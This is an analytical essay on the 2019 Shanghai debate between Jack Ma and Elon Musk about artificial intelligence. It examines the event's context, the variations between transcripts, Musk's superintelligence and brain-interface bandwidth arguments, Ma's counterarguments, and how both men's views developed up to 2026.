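# The 2019 debate between Jack Ma and Elon Musk on artificial intelligence

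## The event and the two speakers

On 29 August 2019, Jack Ma and Elon Musk talked about artificial intelligence for about 45 minutes in front of a packed hall in Shanghai. Ma was co-founder and chairman of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Musk ran the American carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. They spoke at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event backed by the Chinese state. Musk said that computers would soon surpass people in every way, and that people should hurry to connect their brains to them. Ma said that people could never make anything smarter than themselves and that AI was no threat. CGTN (2019), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reported that the Chinese press and internet users were calling it the "clash between the two Mas", since Musk's name in Chinese is Masike. Many viewers made fun of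 the conversation afterwards.

### The conference and the trade war

The Chinese government had made AI a national goal two years before the debate. On 20 July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, according to *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a research project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* quotes the target as a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030.

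Shanghai held the first WAIC in 2018. It drew 170,000 visitors, according to *Shanghai hosts 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference to boost innovation* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The second ran from 29 to 31 August 2019, with the World Expo Center on the Huangpu River as its main hall. A deputy mayor had presented the plans in June alongside officials from the national ministries of industry and of science, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference will be held in Shanghai* (2019). Li Qiang, then the Communist Party's secretary for Shanghai and later China's premier, gave the keynote at the opening. Zhu (2019), in *WAIC*, put the number of guests and speakers at about 500 and reported that ten companies joined a national AI platform during the opening. The platform had previously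 had only four members, one of which was Ma's company, Alibaba.

The debate came at an awkward time for Musk. Six days earlier, President Donald Trump had written on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered" to start looking for alternatives to China. Gallu (2019), in *Trump Poised to Escalate China Trade War Even Further Within Hours*, noted that it wasn't clear what legal authority a president would have for this. Trump was responding to new Chinese tariffs on $75 billion of American goods. The tariffs mattered a good deal to a carmaker like Tesla, because China was going to bring back a suspended 25% duty on American cars in December and add 10% on some of them. With the existing general duty, the total could reach 50%.

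Tesla was about to open a factory on the edge of Shanghai. It had broken ground in January 2019, owned the factory outright, and was the first foreign carmaker to benefit from a change in Chinese policy, according to China Services Info's *Elon Musk says progress at Tesla Shanghai factory is mind blowing* (2019). Xinhua's *Top speed at Tesla Shanghai gigafactory* (2019) described a plant of 864,885 square metres on land that had been empty when Musk last visited, just over seven months earlier. The South China Morning Post's *AI face-off* put the cost at $5 billion and the planned initial output at 250,000 cars a year, with production to start by the end of 2019. China was already Tesla's second-largest market, and sales there had risen by more than 40% in the first half of the year, to nearly $1.5 billion.

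Musk used the stage to praise the builders of the $5 billion plant he was about to open in the city. Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba's Jack Ma Sound Grounded* interpreted his presence at a government-backed AI conference as a signal to Washington and a boost to China's 2030 goal. It may well have had those effects, but the plant alone seems reason enough for him to have accepted the invitation. Neither man mentioned Trump or tariffs.

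### Who they were that week

Ma was 54, the richest person in China, and twelve days from retirement. Bach (2018), in *Who Is Alibaba's New Chairman, Daniel Zhang?*, had reported a year ahead that Ma would hand the chairmanship to Zhang, already the chief executive, on 10 September 2019, Alibaba's twentieth anniversary. The Philippine News Agency's *Jack Ma retires as Alibaba's chairman* (2019) confirmed that the handover took place that day. Ma also co-chaired a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, and had argued in a speech in Chongqing that Monday that China and the United States could only enter the digital era together. Ma was not an authority on AI and didn't claim to be one, telling Musk a few minutes in, "I'm not a tech guy".

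Musk, who was 48, had been warning about AI for years. The South China Morning Post recalled that he had called it humanity's "biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon", and in 2017 joined about a hundred robotics and AI leaders in urging the UN to act against autonomous weapons. As a remedy, Musk could offer a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, which his company Neuralink was developing. He had said in an earlier television interview, summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, that people must merge with machines to overcome the danger. The audience in Shanghai therefore heard little new about AI from Musk, and little from Ma except a remark about working hours.

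### Format and running order

The debate had no moderator. ITPro's *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in AI threat* noted that the two men took no questions from the host or the audience, while the South China Morning Post reported that they had to answer prepared questions from Chinese internet users. The transcript suggests that these reports can both be right. The two men spoke English throughout, and Ma chose when to change the subject ("Pick up another topic?"). Each time, he asked a polished question, such as what knowledge or skills would be useful "to master the future", and usually answered it himself before Musk could. He was probably reading from a list. An announcer interrupted once to say that five minutes remained.

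Ma's prompts divide the conversation into five parts (AI, Mars, jobs, education and life), though the discussion within each part was less structured. He and He (2019), in *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai*, also counted five themes.

- **AI.** Musk opened with a joke (the Chinese word for love, *ai*, sounds like the English letters to some ears) and went on to how far machines would outstrip people. Ma replied that AI would help people understand themselves.
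- **Mars.** Ma asked why Musk wanted to go there. Musk gave a long answer about preserving consciousness, and Ma preferred to improve the Earth.
- **Jobs.** Ma foresaw a working week of twelve hours. Musk thought AI would make jobs "kind of pointless".
- **Education.** Ma wanted more art, singing and dancing in schools, and then remarked in passing that people could never create anything smarter than themselves. Musk disagreed, and they argued about it for several minutes. From there Musk drifted to the idea that we live in a simulation, then to falling birth rates, on which the two agreed. Ma finished with love, as something that has no logic and so lies beyond machines.
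- **Life.** Ma offered Musk the choice of a last topic, suggesting cars. Musk chose life, and they closed on ageing, the environment and death.

The debate's central dispute, over whether machines can be smarter than people, began as a digression from a question about schools. It does not seem to have been on Ma's list, and this partly explains why neither man had prepared an argument.

The talk dealt with the dangers of AI much less than its reputation suggests. By a rough word count, the opening exchange and the later dispute about AI together make up somewhat over a third of the transcript. The discussion of Mars was about as long as the dispute. Most of what the two men said about AI concerned its abilities rather than its dangers.

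*Superintelligence* means a machine intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Some people expect computers to develop superintelligence rapidly, in what TechNode (2019), a news site on Chinese technology, called an intelligence explosion.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A superintelligent system could in principle still follow orders, while a much weaker one could escape control if it ran on machines its owners couldn't access. The phrase "human control" may be taking on a broader meaning in Chinese politics. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 WAIC read a Communist Party essay as extending it to preserving human judgment and power in general.

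Musk talked at length in Shanghai about superintelligence but hardly at all about loss of control. He asked what one should do about machines so much smarter than people, admitted he was not sure, and added, "I hope they're nice." He twice mentioned the end of civilisation in connection with computers, but each time as the alternative to further progress. He said, for example, that either games will become indistinguishable from reality or civilisation will end. That is a claim about how hard progress is to stop, and it does not specify what would end civilisation. Ma said that AI was not a threat and that machines controlling people was "impossible". Neither speaker described how an AI system might hurt anyone.

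### The record

Boreham and Ding, in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, published what appears to be the whole conversation on SHINE, a Shanghai news site. The quotations here and below use it as their base text. It has many slips typical of hurried transcription. For example, Neuralink appears as "Neurolink", and Ma gives the number of babies born in China each year as 1,800, when the real figure is many millions. Other outlets printed parts of the conversation, and their wording sometimes differs in ways that change the meaning.

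| Passage | Boreham and Ding | Another report |
|---|---|---|
| Musk on humanity as a "bootloader" | for "biological super-intelligence" | for "digital super-intelligence" (ITPro) |
| Musk on what people should assume about themselves | "we are bred out" | "we are very dumb" (Oberoi (2019), in *Elon Musk or Jack Ma*) |
| Musk on Musk's own temperament | "a naturally optimistic person" | "not a naturally optimistic person" (He and He) |
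| Musk on China | its future "looks very impressive" | "China is the future" (China Services Info) |
| Ma on resources worth less than the human brain | "coals" | "clothes" (Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019)) |

"Digital" is certainly right in the first case. A bootloader is the small piece of code that starts a computer, and Musk meant that biology had to come first so that silicon could follow. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 post in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the boot loader for "digital superintelligence", and an April 2025 post that repeats the phrase. "Very dumb" is an easy choice too, because "bred out" makes no sense and Musk's next words were that people can make things smarter than themselves.

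The Shanghai transcript is the better one on Musk's temperament, because Musk immediately went on to deny preaching "doom and gloom", which would be odd after confessing to pessimism. The remark about China is harder to settle without the recording. The version in the table's last column is more flattering to the hosts, and the longer transcript is probably more reliable.

Editing also changed the order of the conversation. The extracts that Bloomberg prepared and Caixin published put Musk's opening claim that AI will be much smarter than the smartest human immediately before Ma's statement that machines will never control people. In the full transcript, the two men discuss Mars, jobs and education in between. The extracts make the debate seem quicker and more pointed than it was. Their introduction also describes Musk as fearing that "doomsday is coming", which is much stronger than anything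 he said about AI that morning.

Accounts differ even on how the debate ended. Boreham and Ding give Musk's last words as "Fight for the light of consciousness", after Ma said "it's great to die". In an AFP report carried by NDTV, Musk answered Ma with "That's probably true"; Musk may have said both.

Oberoi placed the debate on a Wednesday, and nearly everyone else on Thursday 29 August. It took place in the morning in Shanghai, when it was still Wednesday evening in New York, so time zones probably explain the difference. AFP called it an "hour-long talk", while He and He, ITPro and the South China Morning Post all said it lasted 45 minutes. The transcript runs to roughly 6,000 words, which is an ordinary speaking pace for 45 minutes but a slow one for an hour.

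## Musk's case that machines will far surpass people

Musk first complained that people picture AI as a smart human, when he expected it to end up much further from us. In Boreham and Ding's transcript, he said that chimpanzees can't really understand people and that to them we "just seem like strange aliens". He thought machines would seem roughly that way to us, and said he would find it "amazing" if the difference were only that small.

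The comparison with chimpanzees supports Musk's case because they are close relatives of ours with similar brains, yet only people have cities and rockets. If a fairly modest difference in brains can do that, there is no obvious reason to think human intelligence is near the limit. Computers also work much faster than people. Musk said that a millisecond is "an eternity" to a machine with many exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second) but nothing to us.

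Musk said the biggest mistake AI researchers make is "assuming that they're intelligent", and that many of them could not imagine anything smarter than themselves. GeekWire, reporting the same day, contrasted this with researchers' view that machines would not match general human intelligence any time soon. But if people can't imagine a mind far above their own, Musk can't either, and he has no way of telling how wide the gap will be. The chimpanzee comparison shows that large gaps between minds are possible, but it gives no reason to think engineers will produce one and no indication of when. It also leaves out the advantage people have in being able to design, train and test the machines, which chimpanzees could not do with humans.

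### Progress, or the end of civilisation

Musk based his prediction that machines would far surpass people on how fast computers improve. He compared Pong, a video game from forty or fifty years earlier made of a few rectangles and a square, with the photorealistic simulations that millions of people could play at once by 2019. Given "any rate of improvement at all", he said, games will become indistinguishable from reality unless civilisation ends first. He later argued similarly that either computers will soon far surpass people "in every single way" or civilisation will end.

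Musk argued that machines would eventually far surpass people as long as computers kept improving and nobody destroyed the world. His argument allowed for progress to slow by a factor of a thousand, because even ten thousand years is very little compared with the universe's 13.8 billion.

Musk's argument does not strictly hold, because something can improve forever without reaching a given level. If each century brings half as much improvement as the one before, the gains are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their sum never reaches 2. A civilisation improving at that rate would never build superintelligence if doing so required a total of 3. Musk therefore has to assume that the gains in technology don't shrink too quickly, and the age of the universe is not evidence for that. He also has to assume that progress in video games indicates progress in intelligence, but better games show only that computers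 have become very good at drawing pictures. To show progress in intelligence, he needed the record of chess and Go programs, which he brought up only when Ma pressed him for examples.

Musk's two options also leave out the possibility that civilisation survives and machines never reach that point. Physics or cost might halt progress, or people might decide to stop, as many countries have done with human reproductive cloning. His best reply would be that a ban has to hold everywhere and permanently, because a single group could restart development by breaking it. That reply is hard to dismiss over a period of ten thousand years.

 

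The reply is much weaker over a few decades. The long view also doesn't support Musk's urgency, since an argument that works as well for the year 12000 as for 2030 gives no reason to hurry. Yet he said in Shanghai that machines would surpass people "soon" and that "we don't have much time". Those claims depend on the actual pace of AI, and he offered little evidence of that pace that morning beyond board games.

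If progress continues, humanity's part in it may be small. TechSpot's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma discuss AI* quotes Musk describing humanity as a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. It is hard to dispute that biology had to come before silicon, but the image also suggests that people will hand over control completely, as a boot loader does. Musk gave no argument that they must, and he said he didn't know whether such rapid change was good or bad. He returned to the image in an interview with Tablet, an American magazine, on 1 December 2026. In the edited Chinese translation by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he adds that he is still on humanity's side.

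Musk proposed settling Mars in case civilisation on Earth ends. He said there is always some probability that an outside force or an "internal unforced error" will destroy civilisation or leave it too weak to reach another planet. Life can now spread beyond the Earth for the first time in the planet's 4.5 billion years, he argued, and nobody knows how long that will remain possible. He therefore wanted to spend half a percent to one percent of the world's economic output on a second home for consciousness, which would be more than people spend on lipstick but less than they spend on healthcare. He meant this as insurance and said he did not think the Earth was doomed. A colony that could survive without supplies from Earth would be a good hedge against an asteroid, but it looks like a poor one against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably go to Mars too. Musk did not claim in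 Shanghai that a colony would protect against that threat.

### The bandwidth argument

Musk argued that even if AI turns out to be benign, "we will just be too slow", and that for a computer, dealing with a person would be like "talking to a tree". His concern was bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. He put human communication at "a few hundred bits per second", or perhaps a few thousand if one is generous, and said that a computer can easily manage a terabit. A terabit is a million million bits, roughly three billion times as much as 300 bits.

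This led him to Neuralink. Musk argued that people are already cyborgs, since losing a phone feels like losing a limb, but that their connection to their devices is too slow. In his view, phones have made input slower, because people now type with two thumbs instead of ten fingers, and a direct link to the brain would remove the need to type. "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", he said, and he hoped that other companies would also build such links.

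His figure for people was too high. Six days after the debate, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) published *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, which reports measurements of speech in 17 languages. They multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second and got around 39 bits per second across the languages. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, which nearly cancels the difference. For example, about eight syllables a second at 5 bits each give the same rate as about five a second at 8 bits.

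In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of human performance from almost a century of research and arrived at an even lower figure. They concluded that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. In their simplest case, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's output is 10 bits per second. The same method gives 13 bits per second for speech at a comfortable pace. This is lower than the 39 found by Coupé and colleagues, probably because the method subtracts more of what a listener could have guessed from context. Musk's "few hundred" is closer to the rate for speech stored as plain text, at eight bits a letter, with nothing subtracted.

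| Estimate of human output | Bits per second | Advantage of a one-terabit machine |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, generous version (taken as 3,000) | 3,000 | about 330 million times |
| Musk, "a few hundred" (taken as 300) | 300 | about 3.3 billion times |
| Coupé and colleagues, speech | 39 | about 26 billion times |
| Zheng and Meister, typing | 10 | 100 billion times |

The published numbers therefore make Musk's gap between eight and thirty times wider. They also imply that watching is about as slow as typing, measured by the information a person uses, whereas Musk thought video let people take in information many orders of magnitude faster than they give it out. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the brain uses almost none of that to decide what to do.

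### Whether a faster link would help

Zheng and Meister think that the brain itself, more than the speed of fingers and tongues, limits how fast people can communicate. If they are right, a wire into the brain would not remove the limit. Their neatest evidence comes from blindfolded Rubik's Cube contests, in which competitors study the cube and then solve it from memory, so the inspection can be timed separately from the turning. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. In a recent world-record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent roughly 5.5 seconds on inspection, which works out to just under 12 bits per second in a phase that requires little hand movement.

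Many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express in real time. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain, once connected to a computer, would communicate with it at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agreed that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit, but said that nobody really knows why it exists.

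The prediction could still turn out wrong. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so the brain may contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, though how fast is unknown. The figure of 10 bits per second is also approximate. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising an object at a glance. But the gap Musk described is a factor of billions. Even if a link made people a thousand times faster, at 10,000 bits per second, his terabit computer would still be a hundred million times faster than they were.

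The implants that Zheng and Meister reviewed were slower than a good typist. One decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. Even these speeds greatly help someone who can't speak or move. Jiang expects more gains of this kind, partly from software that predicts the next word. But the user still has to choose and confirm what to say, and extra electrodes do little to speed that up.

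Musk also hoped that Neuralink would send information into the brain. He said in Shanghai that people could eventually use it to "upload any subject instantly", as characters in *The Matrix* do when they need to fly a helicopter. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write plain facts into a brain, but argues that skills would be harder to transfer. A pianist's ability depends on the size of the hand, the control of its muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying the activity of one pianist's brain into another person would work only if the two people matched in all of these.

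A more basic difficulty is that Musk described two gaps, one in intelligence and one in speed of communication, and Neuralink addresses only the speed. A chimpanzee connected to a human brain by a perfect data cable might receive a great deal that it could not understand. If the machine did the thinking instead, the person would mostly be a passenger, and Musk himself described the aim as to "go along for the ride".

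Slow communication may also matter less for giving orders than Musk implied. A few words can start or stop a very large computation, provided the machine follows them. His worry seems sound when it comes to checking what the machine has done, since a person can only read so fast. In the interview that Axios summarised, Musk had given another reason for Neuralink, which was to spread intelligence widely so that governments and large corporations did not monopolise it in digital form. Because that goal concerns access to AI, a brain implant would serve it only if it gave people something that a phone or a keyboard could not.

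### Musk's record before and after Shanghai

Musk had compared people to apes before. In the Axios interview, he said that once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into small habitats, and he mentioned cages and zoos. He called this "one possible outcome for us". He also complained that regulation is "slow and linear" while the threat grows exponentially.

Musk had already tried one remedy before the Shanghai debate. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit competitor to Google, having fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over the dangers of AI. By Musk's account, in Huxiu's translation, Page accused him of prejudice in favour of his own species. In Shanghai he offered Neuralink as the remedy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at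 least six months. He had not included a deliberate stop of this kind in the two options he gave in Shanghai. Within months of signing, he had launched his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2025) reported in July that he found the speed of AI progress "in some ways a little terrifying". He was then planning to put xAI's chatbot, Grok, into Tesla's humanoid robots.

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten. According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he again made the comparison with chimpanzees, which could hardly be in charge of something so much more intelligent. When the interviewer reminded him of his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity, Musk said the risk was "not zero". Asked again about the figure, he talked about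 the heat death of the universe. He said he had decided to "look on the bright side". He thought people would probably be wrong to stop AI even if they had a button for it, since he considered abundance for everyone the likeliest result.

Three months later Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he expects a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking out the boundary and leaving them to get on with their lives (虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026, an edited Chinese translation from October). Before the Shanghai debate he had used confinement to a small habitat as a warning, but now it was closer to a reassurance. On 1 October 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, released an exclusive video interview with him. The caption carried by 中国网 (China Net), *对话马斯克* (2026), lists its topics as Chinese-American relations,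 AI and the future of humanity.

Musk's view of the machines has hardly changed since before the debate, but his advice has changed several times. By 2026 he wanted AI systems that seek the truth and are curious about the universe, because he thought a curious machine would find people worth keeping. He also proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, inspect each other's models for a week or two before release. The Economist's account of the 90-minute interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, does not mention Neuralink. It observes that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since xAI was by then part of SpaceX, which had sold shares to the public.

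Musk's self-interest doesn't make him wrong. He told Isaacson that no single person can stop the race, so one can either watch or take part, and those who take part may be able to steer it. In Shanghai he had used "join 'em" to mean connecting one's brain to the machines, but in 2026 he spoke of deciding to "join the club" of companies that build them. His own history is the best evidence against the idea that joining helps. He told The Economist that founding OpenAI, which the founders of its rival Anthropic later left, had ended up accelerating AI, which "wasn't really my intention".

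## Ma's case that people will stay in charge

Musk's case rested on a forecast, and Ma began by attacking forecasts in general. In Boreham and Ding's transcript, he answers Musk's opening speech by saying that 99.99% of human predictions about the future have been wrong and that the rest were right by accident. The parts of Ma's argument are scattered over the 45 minutes, but together they are more coherent than they sounded on stage. He thought that forecasts of technology nearly always fail, so fear that depends on them deserves little weight. He expected young people to solve whatever problems do appear. He also believed that AI would help people understand themselves, and that it would remain a tool because what matters most in human life follows no logic that a machine could learn.

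### The argument from failed predictions

Ma had reason to doubt forecasts, especially detailed ones. A forecast with five independent steps, each 80% likely, comes true only about a third of the time. Musk's forecast had several steps: machines far surpass people, people become too slow to keep up, and brain implants arrive in time to help. History also partly supported Ma, who told Musk that people had feared for 200 years that new technology would take away all the jobs, and that it had created many instead.

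Musk asked, "Including that one?" and Ma cheerfully agreed. Musk then joked that 80% of statistics are false and let the matter drop. But his question was a good one, because Ma went on to make many predictions himself. He said that people would live to 120, that he was "100% sure" they would be healthier, and that it was "impossible" for machines to control them. If nobody can foresee the future, Ma can't rule out that machines will control people.

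Taken literally, the figure of 99.99% can't apply to yes-or-no questions. Either machines will some day control people or they never will, and one of those predictions must be true, so they can't each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The figure makes sense only for specific forecasts, such as a takeover by a certain kind of machine in a certain decade. This gives Ma a partial defence, since any particular account of a takeover is much more likely to be wrong than right. Dai (2019) quoted a milder version in which Ma said only that most projections about AI are wrong, which is easier to accept. But "impossible" is a claim about every machine that anyone will ever build, so Ma would have done better to say "unlikely", which a single exception wouldn't refute.

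Not knowing the future is also a poor reason to relax. People buy fire insurance because they can't predict fires. Ma seems to have partly recognized this. Shortly before he called control by machines impossible, he asked how people could "make sure" that machines always remain toys and tools, which would take no effort if machines could never take control.

Musk gave a better answer later, when they discussed education. He agreed that human predictions are "not very good", but said that people often don't try, and that they should make predictions and adjust them according to their errors. On that view, a bad record is a reason to forecast more carefully. Ma replied that trying is good and that he never worries about errors, which missed Musk's point that people should measure them.

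### Young people and the street smart

Ma put great trust in the next generation. He said that people lack many solutions today but "the young people will have solutions", and at the end he asked the audience not to take away tomorrow's solutions. He had a sensible point, since problems can be easier to solve once the technology exists. An engineer in 1900 who tried to write rules for air traffic would have got nearly everything wrong, and people who had aeroplanes and radar did far better. Some of the current work on the problems of future AI may be wasted in the same way.

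But this only works for problems that can wait. It also assumes that the young will still be able to correct their parents' mistakes, and Ma and Musk disagreed about whether people will keep that power. When Musk said there was little time left to develop Neuralink, Ma replied that he never worries about things he can't solve and lets other people solve them. If nobody can, he added, "just let it be". I can imagine this being a healthy way to live, but it is a bad rule for a society, because everyone may be leaving the problem to someone else.

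Ma called the attitude of people who worry about AI "college smartness". He contrasted them with "people like us, street smart", who are never scared of AI, think it is great fun and want to change themselves to embrace it. Reuters' *Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma meet for the first time in Shanghai* (2019), a log of video footage, gives the passage in almost the same words, so this is not one of the transcript's errors. Ma apparently included Musk in "people like us", although Musk was probably the best-known person in the hall who worried about AI. Musk replied that Ma's remark sounded like "famous last words".

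Read most charitably, the contrast is between people who reason their way to a conclusion and people who have run things. Someone who has built a company has seen many clever plans fail, and has usually survived by adapting rather than by predicting what would happen. That experience has some value, and Ma had a good deal of it, although he had also been a university lecturer before going into business.

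However, describing the people who worry is not evidence that they are wrong. Street smartness comes from experience, and nobody in 2019 had any experience of machines more capable than people in general. Fearlessness is also not much of a sign of street smartness, since that includes knowing which streets to avoid.

### Self-knowledge and love

Ma thought the main benefit of AI would be self-knowledge. For 200 years, he said, people had tried to understand the outside world, and AI would now help them understand "the inside of the human beings". He gave health as an example, since he believed that people's own behaviour causes most diseases. He also connected self-knowledge with wisdom, saying that smart people know what they want and how to get it, while wise people know what they don't want.

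Ma moved back and forth between claiming that people will use AI to understand themselves and claiming that AI will understand people. Only the first claim clearly leaves people in charge. A shop that knows what its customers want before they do can serve them well, but it can also sell them things they will regret. Ma must have known this, having founded China's largest online marketplace. He was still combining the two claims in April 2025, when he told Alibaba's staff that the aim was to make machines "understand humans, to think like us and do things we can't". Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* that he made technologists responsible for ensuring that AI supports people as well as knowing them. This position is sounder than the one he took in Shanghai because it treats the good outcome as something engineers have to bring about.

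Near the end of the Shanghai conversation, Ma said that machines would always be better than people at things with order and logic, but could never take over things without them, which people would do better. His example was love, which normally has no reason. Hatred is different, he said, because somebody who wants to do harm has a purpose and therefore a logic. He said that Ant Financial, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, taught its machines all the bad things criminals try to do, and that the machines quickly learned to catch them.

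From this he derived the "Q of love", or LQ, which he placed beside IQ and EQ (emotional intelligence). He had used the idea in Davos in January 2018, where he said that a high EQ brought success, a high IQ kept a person from losing quickly, and a high LQ earned respect, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jack Ma on the IQ of love* (2018). In the debate he went further and said people needed LQ to survive, but he didn't say how anyone would measure it.

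The trouble with the argument is that behavior can follow a pattern even when there is no reason for it. People who can't say why they fell in love still behave in fairly regular ways, and a system that learns from examples needs only those regularities. Ma's division fits older software, in which a programmer writes out every rule, much better than it fits the learning systems of 2019. Machines may still be unable to love, if love requires feeling something. But that would show only that they will lack love, and they can run a power grid or a bank without it.

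Ma's account of hatred further weakens his case. If harm has a logic and machines excel at whatever has a logic, then machines should be better at doing harm than at doing good. Ma concluded only that they will be good at catching criminals. He didn't mention the implication about harm, which sounds a lot like what Musk was worried about, and Musk didn't raise it either. Musk made a pun on the Chinese word for love, then agreed that love is the answer in many songs.

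I think Ma's argument works much better as an account of what people will value in one another than as a case that they will stay in charge, because valuing each other doesn't settle who makes the decisions. Few people would want a perfect imitation of a friend if they could have the friend. Musk had made a similar point earlier when he recommended careers in which people simply want to deal with other people.

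### Earth before Mars

Ma's dislike of distant speculation also led him to favour the Earth over Mars. He said it would be great to send a million people to Mars, but somebody has to care about the 7.4 billion on Earth (the true number in 2019 was nearer 7.7 billion). He told Musk that the world needs "a hero like you" but needs more heroes who improve things on Earth every day. He thought clearing rubbish from the oceans was harder than going to Mars. He also joked that getting to Mars was easy, since one step off the top of a building would do it and nobody would come back, and Musk replied that this was not how it worked.

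This is Ma's most persuasive argument. The people on Earth exist and their problems are known, whereas a self-sufficient city on Mars may never be built. Musk's 1% would still leave 99% of the world's resources for everything Ma cared about. That answers the concern about money but not quite Ma's complaint, which was more about where talented people direct their attention.

Ma also suggested a time limit for this kind of concern. He said people can't secure the Earth's future for ever, but they can secure the next hundred years, which is about as long as anyone lives. That limit is a reasonable argument for waiting on Mars, but not for setting aside the danger from AI, because Musk expected machines to surpass people soon, well within the lifetimes of the 7.4 billion people then alive. To dismiss that danger, Ma needed to show that Musk was wrong about the machines.

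### Ma's warnings before Shanghai

Ma had often sounded much gloomier than this. In April 2017 he told a conference of entrepreneurs in Zhengzhou that the next 30 years would bring "much more pain than happiness" as the internet disrupted the economy. The journalist Ramli reported that Ma expected longer lives and better AI to lead to an ageing workforce and fewer jobs. Ma argued that machines should do only what people can't, so that they remain partners and don't replace people.

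Two months later, at a business conference in Detroit, Ma said that the third technology revolution "may cause the Third World War", though Segarra (2017), in *Jack Ma*, also quoted him as saying that "humans will win" against machines. The two statements are compatible because, as Sabin (2017) noted, Ma, unlike Musk, did not expect AI to rise up and kill people, but feared that painful job losses would set people against each other. The Independent quoted him as saying he was telling government leaders to "move fast".

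He repeated the warning at Davos in January 2019, seven months before he met Musk. According to Retail Gazette's *Alibaba’s Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* (2019), he said that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War and the second had caused the Second. He offered little explanation beyond saying that new technology creates worries, which become problems if nobody manages them. At Davos a year earlier, he had said that each revolution leaves the world "unbalanced". His account of the wars is very rough history, since steam power had been spreading for more than a century by 1914. He was also predicting disaster from two past cases, the kind of prediction he dismissed in Shanghai.

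Ma's remarks on his earlier visit to Davos, in January 2018, contrast most sharply with what he said in the debate. On the World Economic Forum's page of quotations, he says that AI and big data are "a threat to human beings", that AI and robots will "kill a lot of jobs", and that the computer "will always be smarter than you are". In Shanghai he said that AI was not a threat and that people were much smarter than computers. The page gives little context, but the remarks about jobs suggest that he meant an economic threat. His reversal on "smarter" is partly a change of vocabulary, since in 2018 he accepted that machines could be smart and reserved wisdom for people, but in 2019 he called machines clever and reserved smartness for people too.

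Ma had used the 2018 version at the same conference. In *Does Your Factory Have AI?*, Xu (2018) reported that Ma told the first WAIC that machines would outsmart people, who should learn to revere machine intelligence because robots have their own thoughts and logic. He pointed out that steam engines had freed human legs without imitating them, and that computers likewise don't copy the brain. The analogy is good, and it counts against his argument in another speech, translated in Pandaily's *Jack Ma*, that machines can't surpass people because people understand less than 10% of their own brains, because building a locomotive didn't require understanding legs very well. He also told the first WAIC that the real worry was whether human wisdom would stagnate (China Daily, 2018).

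The reassuring side of the Shanghai performance was nothing new either:

- In Tianjin in June 2017, nine days after his remarks in Detroit about a world war, he said that robots would "definitely not" replace people in the near future, as Liu (2017), in *How does AI reshape the world?*, reported.
- In Wuxi that September his theme was that people have wisdom and machines have intelligence, according to Fishwick (2017), in *Jack Ma*. Li Qiang, who would open the 2019 WAIC, was then the party chief of the province.
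- In a keynote in October 2017 he called the fear of technology "empty worries", said that no one is an expert on the future, and told the audience to believe in young people. This comes from the South China Morning Post's *The simple reason technology will never replace humans, according to Jack Ma*; Alibaba owned the newspaper.
- In Seoul he told students that people who compete with computers on knowledge will lose and that on wisdom "the computer has no chance". Even Alizila's *Jack Ma*, a report from Alibaba's own news site, has him add that he was concerned about the technology's "potential negative impacts".

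Ma was typically optimistic in Shanghai, but he gave fewer warnings than in earlier speeches. Those speeches had included nearly every part of his case, usually alongside a prediction of lost jobs, social conflict or war. In Shanghai his only warning was that everyone would be "in trouble" if schools did not change, and he immediately added that schools would change.

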